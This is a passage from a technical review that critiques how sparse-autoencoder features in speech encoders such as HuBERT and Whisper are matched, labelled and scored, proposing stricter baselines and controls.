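Some methods make features more repeatable. In the GPT-2 experiments, fewer than 1% of features were unstable in SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, but these SAEs explained less variance than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept those that returned most often and briefly trained the result, with almost no loss of explained variance. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, which made the dictionary 17.6% more consistent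 than the average of six SAE designs on vision and language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on feature consistency, argues that researchers should routinely report a run-to-run score. For speech SAEs, a score for each layer would be more useful than one average because the HuBERT layers differ so much.

### Matches between layers and duplicates within one SAE

AudioSAE also measures coverage between layers. On LibriSpeech, 92 of HuBERT's layer-1 features (1.5%) have a match in layer 4, and 1,466 of its layer-10 features (24%) have one in layer 12. Whisper's figures are higher, at 921 (15%) and 2,692 (44%). Coverage is higher between layers 10 and 12 partly because they are two layers apart, while the other pairs are three apart.

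Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same HuBERT layer agree on only 51–70% of features at layers 10 and 12, so the 24% agreement between the layers is less of a drop than it looks. This comparison assumes that the SAEs on different layers also started from different weights. Aparin and colleagues compare their results with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, which may have made features in different layers look more alike. Giving each SAE its own seed would avoid this problem when comparing layers.

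A feature is a duplicate if its IoU with another feature in the same SAE is above 0.5. On LibriSpeech, HuBERT has 27 duplicates at layer 1, 352 (6%) at layer 10 and 219 (4%) at layer 12. Whisper has 793 (13%) at layer 1 and 230 (4%) at layer 12, and on music its first layer has 1,368 (22%). Duplicates can inflate coverage, because several copies in one SAE may match the same feature in the other. One-to-one matching prevents this. It made almost no difference to Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2, but Whisper's early layers have enough duplicates to justify checking whether it changes the results there.

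### Why HuBERT and Whisper share so few features

Hardly any features match between HuBERT and Whisper. On LibriSpeech, 50 of HuBERT's features have a match in Whisper at layer 1 and 180 (about 3%) at layer 12. At layer 12, only 13 have a match on FSD50K and 6 on music. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the encoders' different training data and objectives are responsible.

The strict threshold alone can't explain why there are only 180 matches, since the same threshold gives 3,164 between two HuBERT seeds, more than 17 times as many. Dead features alone can't explain it either, because at least 4,340 of HuBERT's layer-12 features fired on LibriSpeech, so the 180 matches are at most about 4% of the live features.

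Timing and splitting are harder to rule out. The encoders process the waveform differently, so their features may be offset in time, and a consistent offset of one frame would disqualify every feature that lasts three frames or fewer. An evaluator could test for this by shifting one set of activations by a frame or two and recomputing the coverage. One encoder's SAE may also have a single feature where the other's has several. To test for that, the evaluator could train a probe to predict each HuBERT feature from all of Whisper's features together. If the probe did well on new clips, the two SAEs would hold much of the same information in different units.

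Even if a real difference remained, it would be hard to attribute to the training objective, because HuBERT and Whisper also differ in training data and input format. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) attributes another difference between speech encoders to HuBERT's repeated rounds of training on its own clusters. Chance differences between training runs also matter. *GSLM2* (2026) trained eight speech encoders that differed only in their seed, then trained speech language models on their outputs. On every metric reported, retraining the encoder caused more variation in the results than retraining the language model.

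The missing control is a pair of SAEs trained on two encoders that differ only in random seed. If those SAEs also shared about 3% of their features, the training objective would not be needed to explain the low overlap. Comparing HuBERT-base with WavLM Base would be a useful next step, since their architectures and objectives are similar. The released SAEs for Whisper-small and Whisper-large-v3 already let researchers compare two encoders trained for the same task.

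### Which matching methods work across encoders

| Method | Two seeds | Two layers | Two encoders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, matched one to one | Yes | With caution | No | Ignores when features fire |
| Overlap of active frames (coverage) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sensitive to timing and splitting |
| Correlation of activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few very strong activations can dominate |
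| One SAE trained jointly | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Training can force agreement |

Decoder cosine is meaningless across encoders because the dimensions of one encoder's vectors do not correspond to those of another's. The problem is easy to miss with HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, because both have 768-dimensional vectors and the calculation runs without an error. Methods based on activations avoid this problem, provided that the frames line up in time.

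Joint training builds the correspondence between models' features into the SAE. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) encodes each batch with one randomly chosen model's encoder and trains a separate decoder for each model to reconstruct that model's vectors from the shared code. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models their own encoders and decoders around a common set of features. Each model could use the features without the others, and the shared SAE explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. Its activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs whose features were matched after training.

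Agreement in a joint SAE can come from the training method. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when active features were selected jointly across all four models, but lower correlations when they were selected separately for each model. This is because joint selection makes features fire together by construction. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) goes further and trains its vision SAE on a continuous version of IoU. A high coverage score for such an SAE would partly confirm that training worked, much like a low reconstruction error.

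Ognev and colleagues' design is still useful for comparing encoders, because it gives each model a private dictionary as well as the shared one. The shared dictionary explained about 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. A similar SAE for HuBERT and Whisper could estimate how much of each encoder a common set of features can describe, even if separately trained SAEs would never find that set. Speech is well suited to the method because HuBERT and Whisper already share a frame rate, whereas Ognev and colleagues first had to align four different ways of splitting text into tokens.

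## Scoring whether a feature has a meaning

A feature that appears in every training run still needs a name, such as "laughter" or "the vowel in *see*". The name is a prediction about when the feature will fire, and a useful score tests that prediction on recordings that were not used to choose the name. Several names for speech features were published without a score, and the highest published score, 0.92 for phonemes, is easier to reach than it seems.

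### Listening to the strongest clips

The simplest method is to run the SAE over a collection of recordings, sort the clips by how strongly one feature fires, listen to the top ten or twenty, and write down what they have in common. AudioSAE (Aparin et al.) used 1,000 recordings for this step, from five collections covering read, expressive and emotional speech, and sound events.

The early explorations of Whisper relied on listening to clips. *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a November 2024 blog post by Sadov, followed up earlier work by Ellena Reid on Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. Sadov began with single units of the encoder, without an SAE. One unit had both its strongest positive and its strongest negative activations on the sound "m". Another responded most strongly to "j" and more weakly to "sh", "s" and "ch". The earlier work had treated this second unit as having several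 meanings. Sadov thought it might have one meaning, with the weaker activations reflecting less certainty about similar sounds. Listening to more of the top clips can't settle that disagreement.

His SAEs gave cleaner but still uneven results. One with only 200 features mostly grouped similar sounds, such as "ch" and "sh". A larger one had features for "w", "m" and "r", along with many that never fired. In an SAE trained on everyday sounds, one feature responded to bleating animals, human laughter and bird calls. For Whisper large-v3, he found a feature that fired in pauses where a writer would put a comma. When he multiplied its activation by 100, the transcript filled with commas. This is better evidence for the feature's label than listening alone, though he showed it on only one recording.

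Top clips show only what a feature does at its peak. A feature that fires hardest for laughter may also fire weakly in thousands of frames of ordinary speech. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) addressed this in text by also scoring explanations on randomly selected fragments. In speech, an evaluator could draw clips from every level of activation, including zero. A second listener who knows only the proposed name would guess which clips activate the feature, and the share of correct guesses would be the score.

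### Averaging spectrograms

Instead of listening to clips, an evaluator can look at an average spectrogram for a feature. The evaluator cuts a one-second window around each of the feature's strongest activations, converts the windows to spectrograms and averages them point by point. Patterns shared across the windows stay visible in the average, while the rest blurs.

Aparin and colleagues looked for averages with most of their energy on one side of the centre. Energy on the right means that sound tends to begin when the feature fires, and energy on the left means that it tends to end. They found one feature of each kind in HuBERT's layer 11, 3249 for beginnings and 3081 for ends. In the main text they describe these features as marking the beginning and end of speech, but in the appendix they say they searched for the beginning and end of words. It is hard to tell from an average which description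 is right, because the first word after a pause is also the start of speech. Word boundaries from an aligner would help, because if 3249 marks the start of words, it should also fire at the start of words in the middle of a phrase.

The method gives no score, and it works only for patterns with consistent timing and pitch. Bursts of laughter vary in both, so a good laughter feature may produce a grey smear. A feature with two meanings may produce a picture that resembles neither. Showing a few individual windows beside the average would reveal both problems, and an average around randomly chosen speech frames would show what any speech feature looks like.

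### Matching features to labels

If the recordings already have labels, a program can search every feature for a match. The procedure in AudioSAE has three steps:

1. Collect all features that fire on recordings with the target label, for example "whisper".
2. For each feature, try thresholds in steps of 0.1 between its lowest and highest activation, and treat every recording above the threshold as a detection.
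3. Compute the F1 score at each threshold and keep the feature if any score exceeds 0.5.

Precision $P$ is the share of detections that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of labelled recordings that the feature detects, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Aparin and colleagues found these matches:

| Label | HuBERT layers | Whisper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whispering | 1–5 | None reported |
| Laughter | 1–6 | 1, 6 and 9 |
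| Sighs and sneezes | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Animal sounds, breathing | Not reliable | Not reliable |

The best feature for detecting whispering, number 6106 in HuBERT's layer 4, had an F1 of 0.6. If its precision and recall were equal, it would detect six of every ten whispered recordings, and four of every ten detections would be false alarms. The F1 would be the same if it detected every whispered recording but 57% of its detections were wrong. Most features would score far lower, but this one is still a weak detector, and anyone planning to use it needs to know how often it misses whispers and how often it raises false alarms.

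F1 also depends on how common the label is. A useless feature that fires on every recording has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of recordings with the label. This F1 is 0.5 when a third of the recordings have the label and below 0.1 when 5% do.

Rare labels bring a different risk, which is that a feature can pass by luck because the search takes the best of many. Twelve layers of 6,144 features make 73,728 candidates per encoder. Suppose that only three of 1,000 recordings contain a sneeze and that every feature ranks the recordings at random. A feature passes if two of the three sneezes land in its top four, since its F1 is then 0.57. That happens to about one feature in 28,000, so between two and three of the 73,728 would pass by luck. With ten sneezes instead of three, the expected number of lucky features falls to about 0.002. A few dozen positive recordings would remove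 this risk for random features, but a real feature for coughs or sudden loud noises could still pass as a sneeze feature, however many recordings are used. Choosing the feature and its threshold on one set of recordings and scoring it on another removes the effect of luck. Adding coughs and door slams to the second set would test whether the feature is specific to sneezes.

If all the whispered recordings came from one studio, a feature that detects that studio's microphone would score well on "whisper". The right comparison is normal speech by the same speakers in the same studio.

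A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Aparin and colleagues suggest that animal sounds and breathing are spread over many features, but the labels could also explain the failures. If "animal sounds" covered ten animals equally, a feature that detected dogs perfectly would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, so it would fail. Aparin and colleagues' captioning experiment found a feature for birds chirping, and Sadov found one for bird and insect calls in Whisper, which fits this explanation. Breathing may fail because audiobook readers breathe between sentences and these breaths are usually unlabeled, so correct detections of them would count as false alarms.

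AudioSAE also sorts features into three very broad domains, which are speech, music and environmental sounds. It assigns a feature to a domain if the feature fires more often there than in the others by a set margin, and it repeats the comparison for each pair of domains. In most layers, almost every feature assigned to environmental sounds was also assigned to music. The pairwise comparisons alone could produce this overlap, because a feature that fires on anything except speech would be assigned to music when music is compared with speech, and to environmental sounds when they are compared with speech. Some of these features may therefore indicate only that the audio isn't speech.

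### Phonemes and the any-feature rule

Phonemes are the sound units that distinguish words, such as the "b" and "p" in "bat" and "pat". A forced aligner is a program that uses a recording and its transcript to estimate when each phoneme starts and ends. This gives every frame a phoneme label without a human annotator, although the boundaries can be off by a frame or more.

Aparin and colleagues aligned 1,000 samples from LibriTTS, a collection of English read speech, and labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme filled more than half of the frames in which the feature fired. They counted a test frame as correct if at least one active feature carried the right label. The last layer of Whisper-small scored 0.92, and the last layer of HuBERT-base scored 0.89.

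The trouble is the phrase "at least one". About 50 features are active in an average frame, and the wrong labels among them cost nothing. To see how much this helps, suppose that English has 39 equally common phonemes and that each labelled feature has a random label, independent of the others. With $n$ labelled features active, the chance that at least one has the right label is

$$1 - \left(\frac{38}{39}\right)^n$$

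The last column of the table replaces the random labels with labels that are each right half the time, again with independent errors.

| Labelled features active | Random labels | Labels right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 94% |
| 10 | 23% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 73% | Almost 100% |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of the chance level in AudioSAE, because real phonemes differ in frequency, several features may make the same mistake, and some active features have no label. With random labels alone, reaching 0.92 would take about 97 labelled features per frame, so the features do carry phonetic information. But four features that barely satisfy the majority rule could reach the same score, so 0.92 is weak evidence that any single feature detects a phoneme well. The gap between 0.92 and 0.89 also means little unless the two encoders have similar numbers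 of labelled features active in each frame.

Stricter scores need only the same alignments:

- **Precision and recall for each feature.** Suppose a feature fires in 200 frames, 150 of them "s", and the test set has 1,000 frames of "s". Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.15 and its F1 0.25. AudioSAE's rule would label it "s" and count all 150 frames as successes.
- **One prediction per frame.** The strongest labelled feature decides, after scaling each feature by its usual maximum, and a frame with no labelled feature counts as wrong. In the example with 39 equally common phonemes, random labels then score 2.6% however many features are active. On real speech, the score to beat is the share of the most common class, which may be silence.
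- **Held-out speakers.** The labelling and test recordings should have no speaker in common, or a feature for "a" in one reader's voice could pass as a feature for "a".
- **Shuffled labels.** Randomly reassigning the labels among the features and computing the score again gives the real chance level, because the number of labels and the firing patterns stay the same.

Even a strict score would reveal little about the SAE without a comparison with raw activations, where phonemes already have a simple structure. *[b] = [d]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found linear directions for phonological properties across 96 languages in models trained without transcripts. For example, subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" gives a direction for voicing, and adding that direction to "p" gives "b". We should therefore expect to find phonetic information in an SAE's features. The SAE's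 contribution would be to put that information into single, well-behaved features. Neither the any-feature rule nor a classifier trained on many features at once, which the next section covers, tests whether it does.

In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) searched for phonetic features without using labels. He recorded activations inside the last layer of a HuBERT-large model fine-tuned for speech recognition, using 762,438 frames (about 4.2 hours) of English sentences from TIMIT. He then trained an SAE with 4,096 features, aiming for about 3% of them to be active, and examined the ten features whose activations varied most.

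Parra plotted these features over time and found that they fired in short bursts, which he compares to feature detectors in the brain. However, bursts are expected because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and every feature fires in about 1% of frames by construction because he counted it as firing when it exceeded its own 99th percentile. His comparison with phonological classes is more informative. Four of the ten features were most active on average for affricates, such as "ch" and "j", while three others were active for every class. He also clustered whole SAE vectors, and a few clusters matched silence, vowels or stops such as "p" and "t" fairly well.

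The class averages don't measure precision. If affricates filled 1% of frames, a feature that fired in half of those frames and in 5% of all others would look strongly selective, yet only about 9% of its firings would be on affricates. Parra describes the features as only partly specific to one meaning, which is as much as his evidence supports. Precision and recall for those four affricate features, alongside those for HuBERT's own 1,024 units, would make the claim much easier to assess.

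### Captions written by a model

Comparing features with labels can only identify meanings that somebody has already labelled. In automatic description, a model proposes the name instead. AudioSAE takes the recordings that activate a feature most strongly, joins all the frames in which the feature exceeds 0.1, and cuts the result into two-second pieces. An audio captioning model describes each piece, and GPT-4o mini merges the captions into one description.

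The pipeline found features that the team's labels had missed, including "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping" and "guitar playing". It did badly on speech. For example, it labeled a feature that fires on the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", which is accurate but too general to identify the feature because it fits thousands of others. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and sounds. They add that a feature for the vowel "A" yields a string of different people making the same sound, which the captioner may describe as a conversation.

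The splicing probably makes this worse. If a feature fires for five frames at a time, a two-second piece consists of 20 fragments of 100 milliseconds each, with abrupt joins between them. The captioner was not trained on such audio. The threshold of 0.1 can also include many weak activations, and since most of the test recordings were speech, these bias the description towards speech. Speech descriptions dominated for both encoders, which may be due more to the recordings and the captioner than to the features.

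The AudioSAE descriptions have no score, but a later study shows how to compute one. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied the text-to-speech model CosyVoice3. Its language model handles text and speech tokens in one sequence, so some features fire on text, some on speech and some on both. For each speech feature, they gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro unspliced one-second clips centred on the feature's five strongest activations and asked for a one-sentence label. Gemini then rated from 0 to 10 how well each clip in a second set fitted the label. This set mixed clips of the feature's lower-ranked activations with clips from other features.

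The score is the AUROC, the probability that a clip from the feature receives a higher rating than a clip from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. In layer 20, with 668 features of each kind, labels scored 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for speech features and 0.558 for mixed features. Gemini was therefore much worse at confirming a label such as "the sound of s" than a label for a written word.

A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the label is wrong, or that the scorer can't detect the difference. The last explanation is plausible with one-second clips, because a second of speech contains ten or more phonemes. If a feature responds to "s", many clips from other features will also contain an "s", and the scorer isn't told which moment activated the feature. A test could mark that moment with a short tone or cut the clip to 200 milliseconds. Human listeners could rate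 a sample of the same clips to show how much of the gap comes from Gemini.

High scores can also be misleading. Koriagin and colleagues point out that the same model, Gemini, writes and scores the labels, so any systematic mishearing would raise the scores. Their negative clips come from arbitrary other features, so a label like "female speaker" could score well against them but fail against clips from a neighbouring feature for high pitch. For three features, they also changed the activation during generation. When they raised a laughter feature, the laughter detected by an external classifier rose from 0.015 to 0.791, which supports the label without relying on Gemini. The effect is audible because CosyVoice3 generates audio, whereas with HuBERT an evaluator would have only a change in a vector.

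### Comparing the scores with random baselines

Every method above can seem to find a meaning in features that have none in particular. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by running the same search on material that contains no learned features.

| Control | What the evaluator changes | What an equally good result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw encoder units | Searches the encoder's own 768 numbers | The SAE has not made the property easier to find |
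| Random directions | Projects the activations onto 6,144 random directions, with thresholds set to match the features' firing rates | A wide enough search finds a match anyway |
| SAE with random weights | Fixes part of the SAE at its starting values | The score doesn't depend on what that part learned |
| SAE on an untrained encoder | Trains the SAE on an encoder with random weights | The sound and the architecture are enough |

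All four also need held-out recordings, since the best of 6,144 candidates will usually score better on the recordings used to pick it than on new ones. Raw units need an additional correction, because a search through 768 candidates has fewer chances to find a high score by accident than a search through 6,144. Comparing the best candidate from each search on held-out recordings is fair to both.

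Raw units are a stronger baseline in some parts of a network than in others. Sadov explains that units just after a nonlinear step inside a layer can have meanings, whereas the layer's output could be rotated without affecting the model if matching changes were made elsewhere. AudioSAE works on layer outputs. In language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* found that the individual coordinates of such outputs were no more interpretable than random directions. If the same holds for HuBERT, the raw units in its layer outputs are a weak baseline, about as easy to beat as random directions.

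The evidence on partly random SAEs comes from text. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each SAE and had GPT-4o mini describe each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then used each description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did. Its predictions were correct for 90% of passages with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 88% with one whose decoder directions were kept close to their random starting points.

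Keeping the directions close to their starting points still left them room to learn, however. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points, which allows a perpendicular component of up to 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction could move a long way towards something meaningful within that limit. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should fire. A stricter control fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so that training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7, so learning matters, but a feature can have a passable description even when its firing direction is random.

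In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a classifier on it. At an L0 of 225, accuracy was 0.70 for both the trained SAE and one with a completely fixed random decoder, and 0.65 for the version with a random encoder. They conclude that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which is a problem for label searches. AudioSAE's dictionaries are about a twelfth as wide as their Gemma SAE's, which reduces the risk in any one layer, but a search across twelve layers covers about as many features.

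For SAEs on untrained networks, the evidence again comes from text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether marked words in new passages fitted the explanation. In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly. As a check on the method, the researchers also fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance.

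They offer two possible reasons. The input may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may add such structure themselves. The first is easy to imagine in speech. An "s" has most of its energy at high frequencies and a vowel has most of it lower down, and a network with random weights wouldn't necessarily destroy that difference. An SAE trained on an untrained HuBERT could well have a feature that fires on "s". Training an SAE on plain spectrograms would be another control, and would take even less compute.

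Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not capture. Features from random models tended to fire on one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range of words. A comparable measure for speech would count the voices, neighbouring sounds and recording conditions across which a phoneme feature still fires. A feature that fires on "s" in any voice and over any microphone is better evidence of learning than one that fires on a single spectral shape. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The gap between trained and random was clearer in their smaller models, which start at 70 million parameters. HuBERT-base has about 95 million, so the control may separate trained from random speech encoders better than their headline result suggests.

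A speech paper that predates SAEs, *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, 2020), compared how well trained and randomly initialised networks encode phonemes. Two methods of analysis showed a robust difference when applied to summaries of whole utterances, and the paper says that reporting results for random models is crucial. AudioSAE's label search and phoneme score lack this comparison, which would require training one more SAE per layer and rerunning the existing search.

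### Correlation with brain recordings

AudioSAE's last piece of evidence about meaning comes from brain recordings and doesn't rely on naming features. Aparin and colleagues took public recordings of electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 19 people who each listened to 15 minutes of audiobook. They used one electrode, Pz, on the midline at the back of the head. From each encoder's last layer, they randomly picked 1,000 features that fired at least once a second on average.

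For each feature, they fitted a filter that predicts the EEG signal from the feature's activation at different time lags. They used six minutes of audio to find the lags at which the filter was most positive and most negative. They then tested whether the filter still differed from zero at those lags on the other nine minutes, correcting for the number of tests. About 1% of the Whisper features (roughly 10) and 1.5% of the HuBERT features (roughly 15) passed. Many of these fired mostly on particular vowels.

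Choosing the lags on separate audio and correcting for multiple tests make it unlikely that all these features passed by luck. That only a small share passed isn't strong evidence against the other features, because the correction is strict and the test covers only linear relationships with a single electrode.

Interpreting the correlation is harder because EEG follows the loudness of speech, and vowels are usually the loudest part of a syllable. A feature that fires on vowels would therefore correlate with EEG even if the brain had nothing resembling that feature. One test is whether adding the SAE feature improves prediction in a model that already includes loudness and sound onsets. Raw HuBERT units and random directions should go through the same analysis, since some of them will follow loudness too. All 19 people also heard the same recordings, so agreement among them doesn't show that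 the result would hold for another book or narrator.

Some of the correlations appeared at a lag of almost zero, before the brain could have processed the sound. Aparin and colleagues point to the encoders' access to later audio: a feature may fire only at the end of a sound, when the listener's brain has already begun to respond. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the lags don't measure how long the brain takes to respond to whatever the feature represents. The data support the claim that a few features vary with something in the sound that the EEG signal also follows, which is narrower than the abstract's claim of "alignment with human neural processing".

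## How much a few features reveal, compared with the raw activations

Information about a property such as accent may be spread over all 768 numbers of a HuBERT vector. If an SAE concentrates most of it in ten features, a person could study those ten, even if nobody has named them yet. Top-k probing tests for this by training a classifier on only the $k$ most relevant features. The evaluator has to run the same test on the raw activations, because a few of those numbers may already encode the property.

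### Ranking the features and drawing the curve

1. Run the encoder and the SAE on labelled clips, and reduce each feature to one value per clip.
2. Using only the training clips, score every feature by how well it separates the classes.
3. Keep the $k$ best features and set the rest to zero.
4. Train a logistic regression on what remains, and score it on clips by other speakers.
5. Repeat with larger values of $k$, and plot the score against $k$.

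AudioSAE ranks features by the Fisher score, which compares the spread between classes with the spread inside them. In its usual form, the score of feature $j$ is

$$F_j = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_{jc}-\mu_j)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_{jc}^2}$$

where class $c$ has $n_c$ clips, $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}^2$ are the feature's mean and variance in that class, and $\mu_j$ is its overall mean. Suppose one feature averages 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups of equal size. Its score is 1. A second feature averages 3 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and scores only 0.25.

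*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) instead ranks text features by the difference between their class means. That rule would put the second feature first, because its means differ by 2, compared with 0.4 for the other. Both rules score each feature separately, so the top ten may all carry much the same information, which makes $k$ larger than necessary. Ranking by the weights of a classifier trained on all features accounts for overlap, but near-duplicates then share the weight, so each may rank too low.

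In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues decode the $k$ remaining features into a 768-number vector and train the classifier on that vector. For small $k$ this should change little, since a classifier can normally recover a few dozen values from 768 numbers, but it can't recover 3,000.

### How pooling changes the answer

Here are three made-up features in a five-second clip of 250 frames, under three pooling rules:

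| Activation in the clip | Mean | Maximum | Non-zero mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 in one frame | 0.02 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4.0 in 10 frames, 1.5 in 40 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 in every frame | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first feature's mean is close to zero, but its maximum is the largest of all the features. If the features are inactive in Whisper's padding, averaging over all 1,500 frames divides the means by six and doesn't change the other two columns.

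The maximum and the non-zero mean (taken over active frames only) ignore duration, so a laughter feature that fires at 2.0 gets the same value whether it fires in two frames or 100.

Raw activations need a different rule, because their numbers are rarely zero and can be negative. Taking the maximum of each one works poorly, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with text. They also showed how easily pooling can favour the SAE. With both methods reading only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. With the maximum over all tokens for the SAE and still only the last token for the baseline, they won on 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could use a learned weighted average:

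$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the raw vector at position $t$. Training fits both $q$, which determines how much each position counts, and $v$, which is used to predict the property. The same probe would work on HuBERT's frames, and it is the right baseline to compare with max-pooled SAE features.

### Four tasks in AudioSAE, and a check on vowels

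Aparin and colleagues ran top-k probing on the same four tasks they used to test the full SAE. For gender they used 5,000 clips from LibriTTS, and for noise 2,500 clean and 2,500 noisy clips. For accent they used 1,500 VCTK clips for each of five accents (American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish). For emotion they used five emotions from the English part of ESD, a collection of acted emotional speech.

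About 10 to 150 of the 6,144 features, at most 2.4% of the dictionary, held most of the relevant information for the two-class tasks. The five-class tasks took 500 to 3,000. Because 3,000 features are almost half the dictionary and nearly four times as many numbers as the raw vector contains, it is hard to call the information about accent or emotion concentrated. Part of the gap comes from the number of classes, since the same set of features has to separate five classes at once. Testing American against British speech alone would be a fairer comparison with gender.

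The emotion result also comes from ESD, which had the highest sampling weight of any collection in the SAE's training data, so the dictionary may capture details specific to those recordings. IEMOCAP, another emotional collection, would be a better test because it was kept out of training.

The curves rose faster than with randomly chosen features, so the ranking does pick out relevant ones. But random features are a weak baseline. For vowels, Aparin and colleagues compared the SAE's features with the 768 raw activations of HuBERT's last layer. Using recordings of five people saying the names of letters, they ranked the units in each set by Fisher score and added them one at a time until a classifier could tell one vowel from the others. One or two units were enough in both sets.

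On this task, the SAE did not concentrate the information any more than the raw activations already did. Published alone, the SAE's curve would have looked like a success. Some single raw units in a layer's output are clearly informative about isolated vowels, although the previous section suggested that such units might be no better than random directions.

The vowel test was easy. Each clip contains little besides the letter, and the same five speakers appear in training and test. With five equally common vowels, a classifier that always answers "another vowel" is right 80% of the time. When both methods are close to perfect accuracy, the test can't reveal a real difference between them. Accent and emotion are harder to predict, so a difference could be visible there, but AudioSAE describes a top-k curve for raw activations only on vowels. If 300 raw units predicted accent as well as 3,000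 features, the SAE would have spread accent information across more dimensions than the raw activations use.

### Predicting when Whisper will hallucinate

The hallucination study of June 2026 comes closest to a full comparison on speech encoders. Aparin and colleagues labelled each non-speech clip by whether Whisper's internal filters accepted it as speech. For each encoder layer, they trained one logistic regression on raw activations and another on SAE features. The table gives the AUC (called AUROC in the previous section), averaged over layers. All results use the same test set of 26,963 clips.

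| Training clips | Small, raw | Small, SAE | Large-v3, raw | Large-v3, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN noise | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| WHAM! | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FSD50K | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The SAE features scored higher than the raw activations in every case for large-v3 and lower in three of four cases for Whisper-small. I would not conclude much from either result, because the raw activations were pooled with the plain mean and the SAE features with the non-zero mean, so the gaps of 0.01 to 0.05 may come from pooling. Pooling the SAE features with the plain mean as well would settle that. The raw large-v3 scores for FSD50K also match those for all three collections to two decimals on all five test sets in the study. This may be a copying error, so the 0.77 in the last row needs checking. Scores on a noise collection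 absent from training varied more, as a later section describes.

With the SAE features ranked by classifier weight, the AUC levelled off at 50 to 100 features according to the results section, although the conclusion puts the number at 10 to 25. AudioSAE contains an earlier version of the experiment on Whisper-small, with F1 scores for each number of features:

| Features used | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM! |
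|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| None, every clip called a hallucination | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the share of clips that counted as hallucinations before steering (about 33%, 27% and 51%). A hundred features do nearly as well as all of them, which supports the claim that the information is concentrated. A single feature scores 0.70 on WHAM!, barely better than a rule that ignores the audio, and does worse than that rule on the other two collections. Neither study reports the matching curve for raw units, so it is unclear whether the concentration is due to the SAE.

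### Scoring the change from the dense representation

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, include the raw-activation baseline in their score. They studied neural audio codecs, which compress a recording into a stream of codes and turn the codes back into sound. Codecs are not speech encoders as this report uses the term, but the method requires only vectors and labels, so it can be applied unchanged to HuBERT or Whisper.

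They averaged each clip's vectors over time, trained a TopK SAE on the averages and classified the speaker's accent twice, once from the dense average and once from the SAE's features. The score is the difference:

$$\Delta F1 = F1_{\text{SAE}} - F1_{\text{dense}}$$

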